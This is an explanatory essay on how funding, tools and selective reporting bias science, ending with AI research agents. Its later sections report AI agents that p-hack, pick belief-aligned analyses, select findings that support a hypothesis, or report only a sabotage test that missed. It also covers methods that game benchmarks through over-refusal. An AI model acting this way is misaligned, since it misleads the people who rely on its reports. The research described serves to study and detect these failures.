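
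Joel Morganroth and R.A. Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it reduced irregular heartbeats, which researchers can measure in days or weeks. Testing whether patients live longer takes years and costs far more.

Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths would be unreasonably expensive. Researchers with other views attended but were not on the programme.

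When Winkle later found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose work suited the companies kept their funding, published a great deal, and went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Counting irregular heartbeats gradually became the standard test, even among researchers without industry money.

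The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which had US government funding, finally measured survival. The investigators first checked whether a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, and it did in 75% of patients. They then randomly assigned only the patients whose irregular beats the drug had suppressed to take either that drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, according to the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). According to a later account, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the investigators subsequently stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, partly because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it.

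Researchers dispute how many people the drugs killed outside the trial, though the trial's own result doesn't depend on the answer. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands from a 1995 book by Thomas Moore. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared drug sales with American death rates from coronary disease. The death rate fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no rise when sales peaked, so they concluded that the drugs could not have caused 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year.

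Holman and Bruner argue that the companies didn't need to corrupt anyone. In 1986, when he had industry funding, Morganroth recommended much the same methods as he had before he received any. Many industry-funded researchers also played leading roles in CAST.

Fashion could also explain part of the story. In a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, which publishes on the history of treatment testing, the cardiologist John Hampton described his team's 1980 trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. Patients on the drug had fewer serious irregular heartbeats, but 9 of the 48 died, compared with 1 of the 47 on a placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, chance would put at least nine of the ten deaths in the drug group less than 1% of the time. The team had planned to measure heartbeats, so it attributed the deaths to chance. Several journals rejected the paper, and it was not published until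 1993.

Hampton blames the theories that were fashionable in cardiology and does not mention pressure from the manufacturer. Industry money may have strengthened a fashion that would have existed anyway. We can't tell from the history how much difference the money made, which is one reason to use a model.

### Twenty researchers and a worse treatment

Holman and Bruner adapted a simulation by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In it, 20 researchers can give patients a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, or withhold it, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher does whatever they believe works better, records the results, and shares them with colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

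The researchers use different methods, so they may get different success rates for the same treatment. One might count a steadier heartbeat as a success, while another might count only survival. For each treatment, the model gives each researcher a separate success rate, drawn at random around the true value.

Researchers also differ in how much they produce, from 50 to 100 trials per round. In each round there is a 2% chance that one of them leaves. A newcomer takes over the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy a productive one:

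chance of copying researcher k = k's trials / trials by all the researchers the newcomer could copy

The company funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set amount, such as 0.03. Funding adds a fixed number of trials per round and does not change what researchers believe or how they work.

Suppose a newcomer can copy any of 19 researchers, five of whom use a method that favours the drug, and everyone produces 75 trials. The newcomer has a 26% chance of learning that method. If the company funds 20 extra trials for each of the five, the chance rises to 31%. With 100 extra trials each, it is 45%.

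In the simulations, even a small amount of funding made the researchers much less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made this worse. A wider range of methods also did harm, even without any funding, because some methods made the drug look better than no treatment. The model's rules imply these average numbers for a new community of 20 researchers, with a threshold of 0.03:

| Spread of methods (standard deviation) | Researchers the company would fund | Researchers whose method makes the drug look better than no treatment |
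|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.03 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.06 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

When everyone uses the same method, the company can't bias the field by choosing whom to fund. This doesn't show that fields should avoid variety, because Holman and Bruner centre the methods in their model on the truth. A community with only one method therefore has a correct one, whereas a real field's only method might be wrong.

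The result also depends on researchers never learning that their methods are biased. They change their beliefs about the drug but not about how they measure success, and nobody in the model can run the equivalent of CAST. The model therefore shows how a bias can spread and persist, but not how long it would last in a field that sometimes checks its measures against the outcome that matters.

### Why merit-based public funding can make it worse

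When Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model to balance the company's money, the community became less likely to reach the truth. The agency funds every researcher who produces more than 75 trials per round. At the start, half of the researchers without industry money pass that mark, compared with 90% of those who receive 20 extra trials from the company, so the company's choices help to decide who gets public money as well.

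The agency did much better when it ignored industry-funded trials in judging how productive a researcher was, but a real agency would have to know which trials those were. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Readers could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20% of cases.

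The ties were also concentrated, as industrial selection would predict. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry funding and collaboration, and almost everyone with six or more of these papers had a tie. Industry-linked papers were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove that the money redirected anyone. Companies may also seek out researchers who are already prominent.

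### A funder that learns whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows from the start which methods favour its drug. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company could know this, and suspected that the assumption was producing the result.

The simulation uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices bring rewards. A company starts with no information about 100 scientists who are testing a true hypothesis that is bad for its business. The average scientist has a 55% chance of confirming the hypothesis. In each of 400 rounds, the company funds some of the scientists, sees their conclusions, and becomes more likely to fund those whose conclusions favor its business.

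The company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth and, when their methods varied widely, could lead them to the false conclusion. If the scientists' chances of confirming the true hypothesis had a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, about 31 of the 100 would be more likely to reject it than to confirm it. A company that identified those 31 and funded only them would get mostly wrong results, even though the average scientist in the community is right more often than not.

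The company in the model could find the scientists it wanted only by experimenting. It made half of its choices at random, and a company that committed early to a few promising scientists would have failed. The model also counts results only from funded scientists, so a sole funder has complete control over new evidence. This fits a field that depends on one source of money better than one where universities pay for some of the work.

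When a second funder chose scientists at random, the company could pull the community towards the false conclusion only if the methods varied more. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest considering lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check, much as Douglas does for other reasons. But they did not test a lottery against merit-based funding, and they say researchers should also model the drawbacks.

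### Passing on only the convenient results

Someone can also mislead outsiders without funding any research. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, added policymakers and a propagandist to Zollman's model. The new treatment is better than the old one, which works half the time. The policymakers start out doubtful and learn from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every study and shows the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one. All of the studies are real, and the scientists correctly conclude that the new treatment is better, but the policymakers often become almost certain that it is worse.

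Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each try it on 10 patients per round. On average, a study has one more success than failures. But about 26% of the studies have more failures than successes, by about three on average. The propagandist can therefore pass on about five misleading studies per round, which together have about 16 more failures than successes.

A policymaker who hears from 10 scientists gets 10 net successes from them and 16 net failures from the propagandist, and drifts towards the wrong belief. Hearing from all 20 would be enough to learn the truth, and hearing from 16 would be enough on average. In these figures, the policymaker counts a study twice if it arrives from both a scientist and the propagandist. Without double counting, nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues similarly found that the propagandist had less influence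 when they removed double counting.

Larger studies help a lot. With 100 patients per study, 13% would point the wrong way, but each honest study would provide so much more evidence that hearing from two scientists would be enough. With 1,000 patients, fewer than one study in a thousand would be misleading. Larger effects help for the same reason. Adding scientists can do harm if policymakers still listen to only a few, because the propagandist has more misleading studies to choose from.

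The result depends on policymakers treating the propagandist's studies as a fair sample. Someone who knew about the selection could discount the studies or ask how many there were in total. Selection by a simulated journalist, who tried to be fair by reporting one study on each side, also slowed the policymakers' progress towards the truth but didn't stop it.

Schöppl (2025) thought a choice between two treatments was too simple a model of science, so *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* simulates 30 agents who argue about several connected pieces of evidence. When a quarter of the agents investigated the least informative questions first, the community made larger errors throughout the simulated period. The errors were larger still when that quarter published only misleading facts. Schöppl treats these results as close to a best case, because the evidence in the model is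 finite and even biased researchers eventually help to complete it.

### A laboratory that funds the methods that score well

Applying these models to an AI laboratory is an extrapolation, because they weren't built to describe one. A laboratory with many AI research agents has to decide how much computing power each method gets. It would be natural to give more to the methods whose results score well, and to start new agents with the notes and code of the most productive agents. Computing power would then correspond to the drug company's money, and copying notes and code would correspond to training newcomers.

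Suppose the laboratory measures success by how rarely a model deceives users in short conversations. One method starts with 10% of the computing power and scores well because it teaches the model to avoid lies that are easy to notice. Each week the laboratory increases that method's computing power by half relative to the others. After ten weeks it has about 86% of the total. Methods that look for deception during long, unattended tasks have almost disappeared, although no agent has hidden anything and every score is correct.

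This would be a good way to allocate computing power if the short test predicted what happens in long tasks, but a correlation may not be enough. Irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death, yet suppressing them with these drugs increased deaths. Similarly, training a model to lower its deception score could make a low score an unreliable sign, even if it is a reliable one in models without that training.

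Agents that share weights and training data might use methods so similar that the laboratory has little to select between. That would weaken industrial selection, but the agents could then share an error from the start, and changing the allocation wouldn't fix it.

A laboratory has some advantages over a public funding agency. It knows exactly how much computing power each method has used, so it can compare results per unit of computing power instead of rewarding sheer volume. It can also allocate part of its computing power by lottery, and keep running long tests on models that do well in the short ones. The long tests matter most because only they could show that the short measure was wrong. They are also slow and expensive, which is why the drug trials left survival out.

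## Whether AI research tools narrow the questions studied

Scientists' tools can make some questions easier to study than others, even when no funder is steering the field. Machine-learning tools need many examples to learn from and a score to improve, so they help much more with questions that have both. Scientists who use the tools on those questions may publish faster and attract more citations. This gives colleagues and students a reason to follow them, leaving fewer people to study questions with little data or no clear score.

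AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could learn from structures that scientists had already worked out, and researchers could compare its predictions with measured ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts problems of this kind with the search for better battery materials. A good electrolyte has to conduct ions well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and suit mass production. An AI system can search for high conductivity, but a person has to decide that conductivity is the property that matters most. Bisht and colleagues warn of the McNamara fallacy, which is measuring what is easy to measure and then assuming that everything else is unimportant.

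In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect a similar effect between fields. AI is making hypotheses very easy to generate, but testing a drug or a new material still takes scarce equipment, money and time. Fields whose results a computer can check may therefore advance faster than others.

### The evidence from 41 million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that AI tools narrow the questions scientists study, using 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published their study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, in 2026.

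The team trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers. The model had an F1-score of 0.875 out of 1, which reflects both the share of its picks that were right and the share of AI papers it found. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

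To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper into a point, with similar papers close together. For each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers, measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and it was shorter in all six disciplines.

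The team describes this in their abstract as AI shrinking the range of topics scientists study. But the figure compares two groups of papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so the range of science as a whole may hardly have changed. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which could put them closer together even when their questions differ.

The abstract also reports 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by citations. If ten papers cite the same earlier paper, they form 45 pairs, and the team counted the pairs in which one paper cited the other. The share of such pairs was 22% lower when the earlier paper used AI, which suggests that many people use a popular AI paper without building on one another's work. However, papers that cited an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cited non-AI papers, so AI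 papers don't seem to lead to narrower work.

### Did the tools cause the difference?

Part of the productivity gap may come from the team's definition of an AI user as anyone who had published an AI paper. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 40 papers would have a 26% chance of counting as a user, compared with 3% for a scientist with four. Prolific scientists would therefore be more common among AI users even if AI made nobody more productive.

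A fairer comparison gives a much smaller gap. Hao and colleagues matched scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar early records but never used it. By their tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations. Even this difference might reflect ambition, training or money, and the team acknowledges that it can't fully establish cause.

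The cause of the narrower range of topics is even harder to establish. As with industry funding, the pattern would look the same whether scientists moved to questions that suited AI or were already studying them.

The team did find some support for the proposed mechanism. AI use in a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's funding or earlier citations, but it was higher where papers mentioned data more often. This correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. Counting words such as "dataset" is a rough measure, though, and a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in AI use between topics. Among topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers still covered a narrower range, so plentiful data can't be the whole explanation.

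The study's findings also may not apply to AI research agents. It mostly covers tools that learn one task from one dataset, such as image classifiers. An agent can read the literature and write its own experiments, so a missing dataset may restrict it less. The study would also miss cases where a scientist asked a chatbot what to work on but didn't mention it in the abstract. The 4.8 million papers published since 2023 show the same narrowing, but the team treats that result as preliminary.

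Bisht and colleagues tested current models more directly. They asked 12 models from four providers for new hypotheses that would extend each of 102 papers in materials science and biology. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model were equivalent to 2.9 distinct ones, while ten from ten different models were equivalent to 3.6. For the biology papers, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. These results suggest that asking several models instead of one adds little variety, though people who had all just read the same paper might also have similar ideas.

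### When shared methods help and when they do harm

Researchers can also narrow their methods while working on the same question. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 researchers working on one problem made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In drug discovery, these might include which prediction software to use and which animals to test on. The value of each decision depends on nine others, so a choice that helps one team can hurt another. An AI can advise on ten of the 20 decisions.

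In each round, a researcher has a 10% chance of copying their most successful colleague. Otherwise, the researcher either changes one decision within their own expertise or asks the AI. The basic version recommends that everyone copy the best-performing researcher's choices on the ten decisions the AI covers. Researchers accept a change only if it improves their own result.

The effect of uniform AI advice depended mainly on how easily the problem could be split. When decisions in the AI's half depended almost entirely on one another, the advice improved the final solutions, at least if researchers used it in moderation. When many of those decisions depended on the other half, the advice helped little, and it did harm if researchers relied on it heavily. For example, the best team's software might not suit a team that tests on different animals.

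The simulation also included two remedies:

| Advice from the AI | Problem splits cleanly | Halves depend on each other | Variety of approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | Better solutions with moderate use | Little benefit, or harm with heavy use | Lower throughout |
| Drawn at random from the top 10% of researchers | Better solutions even with heavy use | Little benefit, or harm with heavy use | Lower throughout |
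| One change suited to the individual researcher | Smaller improvement | Substantial improvement | Maintained or slightly higher with light use |

Uniform advice reduced variety by about 25% on average. Variety also fell in cases where solutions improved, so losing it isn't always harmful. The harm came when researchers settled on a decent solution too early or wasted time on advice that didn't suit them. In skilled communities, where researchers could explore 15 of the 20 decisions themselves, solutions often improved faster at first but ended up worse than they would have been without AI. Researchers who could explore only five kept a small gain.

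The model shows how methods can narrow, but it offers little evidence about how researchers choose questions, because all the simulated researchers work on the same problem. It may also understate the harm, since they recognise bad advice immediately. It probably overstates the value of personal advice, because the AI can identify exactly which change would help each researcher.

### Cheaper research can also open questions

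Scientists leave many questions alone because answering them costs too much. At the rates that Chen and colleagues report, 20 hours of work costs $3,000 from a researcher and $80 from an agent. Even if the agent took five times as long, it would cost $400, plus the computing for its experiments. A question whose answer is worth $1,000 is therefore worth studying only when an agent can do the work.

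AI might also take on work that people avoid. Despite their criticisms, Bisht and colleagues think capable AI scientists could help with risky, long-term problems, which human scientists seldom attempt because smaller steps are better for their careers. Fazelpour and colleagues cite advocates who expect AI to point out neglected lines of research and to give small teams skills they could not otherwise afford.

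There is also little evidence that a narrower range of topics makes a field less productive. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the range of topics in a subfield and how often other scientists cited its papers. They take this as a sign that variety does no harm, but it doesn't show that variety helps either.

Whether AI research tools improve coverage depends on whether the studies they make easier add to other work or replace it. Suppose a laboratory runs ten studies a year that have clear scores and ten that don't. With agents, it runs 300 with clear scores and 12 without. The studies without scores have fallen from half of the total to about 4%, but there are more of them than before. The laboratory has lost coverage only if other important questions went unanswered because people stopped working on them to supervise the 300. It could still wrongly take the 312 studies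 as a sign that it had covered every important question.

### Ten failures that people chose in advance

The alignment experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how much agents can achieve on questions that already have scores. Chen and colleagues, who ran it, chose ten alignment failures because they were widely studied and might plausibly appear in a model in public use. These included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material the model is processing).

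The team then chose benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9, so that the agents had room to improve it, and above 0.05, so that a low score was unlikely to mean the model simply lacked the ability. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 gradable items. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude rare failures. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations would score about 0.9999 on an ordinary benchmark of that behaviour, however serious the misbehaviour was.

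Anthropic reports that, within these limits, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and the team implemented the ideas for them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

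The comparison favours the agents, because they could test a method, see its score and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never saw a result. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% averages the best methods from several runs, each with many attempts, and the 20% averages six people's proposals. Comparing the best method from each side, Anthropic puts the agents' advantage at 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

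They see the experiment as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. If that works, a new benchmark becomes more valuable, since agents can start on it at once. This gives laboratories a reason to turn neglected questions into ones they can score. But it also means people's choice of benchmarks largely decides what the agents work on.

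The agents' methods also became very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In another test, the team gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. The variety of the agents' methods fell from the equivalent of about 3.7 equally common types, out of eight, at the start to about 1.3 in the second half of the run.

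This did not obviously hurt their scores, and agents that started with a variety of human ideas did no better than the others. In a separate test, the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. Under this rule, the winning method for power seeking did much better in a behavioural audit, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

### What ten successes say about an eleventh failure

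The experiment gives good reason to expect that agents could also reduce an eleventh failure if someone built several sound benchmarks for it, but much less reason to expect that fixing the ten failures would also fix the eleventh.

The improvements didn't always carry over, even to other tests of the same failure. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Methods that had to improve several benchmarks at once transferred better, but some of the unseen tests were closely related to the ones the agents had worked on. For power seeking, for example, the unseen test was a different set of games from the same benchmark.

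Training can also cause problems that a score doesn't measure. The main experiments dealt with one failure at a time, so a method could have made another failure worse without affecting its score. The team later ran agents for a week on larger models and scored ten kinds of harm together. On one of these models, the highest-scoring method reached 48, while the best method the team accepted reached 21.6. The team rejected the higher-scoring method because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. They had set up a check for this in advance because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safer.

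A method could pass the checks even when the team measured a side effect. In the main experiments, the winning methods lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The team didn't measure political bias, and its checks on general ability covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following.

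A laboratory could test how far the gains spread by hiding one of the ten failures from the agents entirely, scoring them on the other nine, and then measuring the hidden one. It could repeat this for each failure. If results on the hidden failure usually improved, the laboratory would have some reason to expect benefits beyond its list. If they sometimes got worse, it would know that improving the scored failures can worsen others.

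## Selective reporting when AI agents run many experiments

An AI agent that runs hundreds of experiments has to leave most of them out of its report, and checking the ones it includes reveals nothing about the rest.

### Rosenthal's file drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the problem its usual name in *The "File Drawer Problem" and Tolerance for Null Results* (1979). Journals prefer studies that find an effect, so researchers tend to leave the others unpublished in a file drawer.

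Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Suppose scientists run 1,000 studies of effects that don't exist. About 50 will be statistically significant anyway. In the worst case that Rosenthal described, journals publish those 50 and the other 950 stay in drawers.

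Rosenthal also suggested a way to judge whether a drawer could be big enough to overturn a published finding. He calculated how many hidden studies, with an average effect of zero, it would take to make the combined result lose its significance:

hidden studies needed = (K × Z)² / 2.706 − K

K is the number of published studies and Z is their average z-score, which measures how far a result lies from zero compared with the error expected by chance. Rosenthal applied the formula to 94 experiments on whether one person's expectations affect another person's behaviour. Their average z-score was 1.014, so it would have taken 3,263 hidden studies to overturn them, more than psychologists were likely to have hidden.

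The weak point is the assumption that the hidden studies average zero. People may hide studies because the results went the wrong way, which would put the average below zero. With an average of −0.5, about 140 hidden studies would be enough to overturn the combined result of the same 94 experiments.

### What twenty tests can produce

Even a single project can have a file drawer of unreported null results. If there is no real effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one positive result in n independent tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

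| Independent tests of effects that don't exist | Chance of at least one positive result | Positive results expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 5 |

Tests on the same data often overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than the table shows. But an agent can easily run enough extra tests to offset this.

Suppose an agent tries 20 training methods for making a model lie less. None of them works, but one appears to, with a p-value of 0.03, and the agent writes a paper about it. A reviewer who re-runs the code on the same data will get 0.03 every time. Repeating the experiment on new data will probably not reproduce the result, because a useless method has only a 5% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 again. Neither check will reveal that the agent tried 19 other methods.

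A reader who knew that number could correct for it. The simplest way is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this gives a threshold of 0.25% and brings the chance of at least one false positive back to about 5%. The agent's result would clearly miss the corrected threshold, but a reader who thinks there was only one test has no reason to make the correction.

New data are also less of a safeguard when an agent can run many experiments. If an agent tries 400 useless methods and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 20 will pass the first test and about one of those will pass again on new data.

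In safety research, the convenient result is often that a test found no problem. Suppose a model sabotages code, and a test for sabotage catches this 90% of the time. An agent that runs 20 independent versions of the test has an 88% chance of getting at least one result that misses the sabotage. If it reports only that result, a reviewer who re-runs the test with the same settings will get the same result and wrongly conclude that the model behaved well.

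### Opposite conclusions from the same data

An agent can also produce a desired result by analysing one dataset in many ways. An analysis path is one complete set of choices about data, variables and model that leads to a reported result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how much an agent's starting beliefs affect which path it reports.

They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration changes support for the welfare state, and what effect coffee has on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question they wrote two short personas with opposing beliefs. On immigration and coffee, one persona was in favour and the other against. On the other two questions, one believed in the effect and the other doubted it. All the agents were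 told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result.

Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, logged the results, and used them to decide what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its finding. With 20 agents for each persona on each question, there were 160 reports.

A different AI model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the reports without knowing that an AI had produced them. Three people rated each report, and at least two of the three passed it in 31 of the 40 cases (78%).

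The reports that passed still disagreed in the direction of the agents' beliefs. In an earlier study, 42 teams of human researchers analysed the same immigration data. The average estimates of the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the share of immigrants. The corresponding gap between agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Pro-coffee agents reported more benefit from coffee than anti-coffee agents. On social media and gut bacteria, agents who believed in an effect reported larger effects than sceptical agents.

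Miao and colleagues then scrambled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing personas still reached opposing conclusions, in line with their beliefs, although the gap shrank from 2.0 points to 0.8.

According to the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results in the first round. The gap grew as they chose what to try next, and grew again when they picked a final model. For example, two agents found nearly identical negative links between immigration and support for welfare, and each responded in a way that would look sensible in a paper. The anti-immigration agent recorded the link as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and planned a new model to remove them.

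Some analytical choices had a large effect on the estimate. Analyses that measured the number of immigrants living in a country mostly found a negative effect, while those that measured new arrivals tended to find a positive one. Pro-immigration agents measured new arrivals more often. Given one positive and one negative analysis, a program using only the analytical choices could tell which was which 92% of the time.

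The pass rates do not prove that the analyses were good. Another AI agent had repaired some statistical errors before the review, and the reviewers saw a summary of each analysis instead of its code. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another. But readers of published papers usually have to judge from similar information, so the experiment is a fair test of what they would notice.

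Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per model. In 1979 a file drawer of 3,263 unpublished studies was hard to imagine. That many agent runs would now cost about $5,500, although they would re-analyse existing data, not collect new data.

### How unusual is the reported analysis?

Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, short for multiverse value. It compares a reported result with the results of other reasonable analyses of the same data:

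m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

An m-value measures how unusual a result is compared with the results of other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how surprising it would be if researchers repeated the same analysis on new data. If 1,000 analyses passed review and only ten gave a result as negative as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.02.

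Calculating it requires a large collection of reasonable analyses. Human researchers seldom record the models they try and discard, but agents can log all of theirs. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed review. This cost about $100. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The middle 95% of results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The range was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval, so relying on that interval would have badly understated the uncertainty.

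They then compared 897 analyses by the human teams with this collection. If those analyses had been typical, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the human teams' statistically significant results, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results. One anti-immigration team had reported a strong negative effect with a z-score of −12.2, which looks overwhelming on its own. Its m-value of 0.03 means that only about 66 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result that negative.

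Miao and colleagues take the excess of extreme results as a sign of selective reporting, but some human analyses may look extreme only because the agents' collection of analyses is incomplete. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. An unusual analysis can also be the best one, if its author noticed a problem that others missed.

The m-value also depends on who makes the collection. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an extreme anti-immigration result look ordinary, without any change to the data or the result. Miao and colleagues accept that the value depends on the agents, personas and prompts, and say that researchers should report these. When they rebuilt the collection with a different company's model, 93% of the judgements about whether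 a human result was extreme stayed the same.

### When agents refuse, and when they search

Whether AI agents search for a significant result can depend on how the request is worded. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. When a prompt asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. They tried many statistical models and produced inflated estimates when the prompt described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The inflation was larger where the study's design left more choices open.

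The agents were therefore responding to how the request sounded, which is a weak safeguard. Exploring many models is a good way to report uncertainty if the researcher reports all of them. An agent can't tell from such a request whether the user will later quote only the largest estimate.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran four AI models 4,946 times on three datasets, with prompts that ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for support. An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and passed 67%. It rejected 57% of runs under the most aggressive prompt, compared with about 22% under the neutral prompt and prompts that only stated a belief about the hypothesis.

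The prompts still affected the conclusions of runs that passed. Agents under the most aggressive prompt supported the hypothesis more often than agents under the sceptical prompt, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, smaller than the effect of belief that Miao and colleagues found. Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI analysis also publish a range of alternative analyses and the exact prompts.

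Newer agents may be less swayed by a stated belief. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, 20 times each. Most of the agents' estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in the original study, and they reported them that way. Telling the agents to think like a researcher who opposes immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions.

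When directly instructed to select findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. It had left out the rule for turning the estimates into a conclusion. A reader could catch this from the full set of estimates but not from the conclusion alone.

Other evidence suggests that agents can report disappointing results faithfully. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden experiments. Balani and Panda asked a language model to explain summaries of results, some from a large study that found no effect and others from a study too small to settle the question. Under neutral instructions, the model misrepresented the findings in only one of 60 responses.

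When the prompt urged the model to search for anything meaningful, it still didn't invent an effect in the large study. But it misdescribed the small study in all 30 responses, mostly by treating it as good evidence of no effect. That mistake could be serious in safety work, because a test of 24 conversations could easily miss a model that deceives users once in 100 conversations, and a confident report of "no effect" would hide that possibility.

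Balani and Panda's experiment has two limits. The model only described results that someone else had chosen, so it had no experiments of its own to leave unreported. Also, another AI model did the scoring.

### Replaying the agent to correct its result

Gunsilius and colleagues let AI agents choose which results to report from a simulated trial of an employment programme. The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured at two dates. The programme had no effect on any of them. The prompt asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it explore the data.

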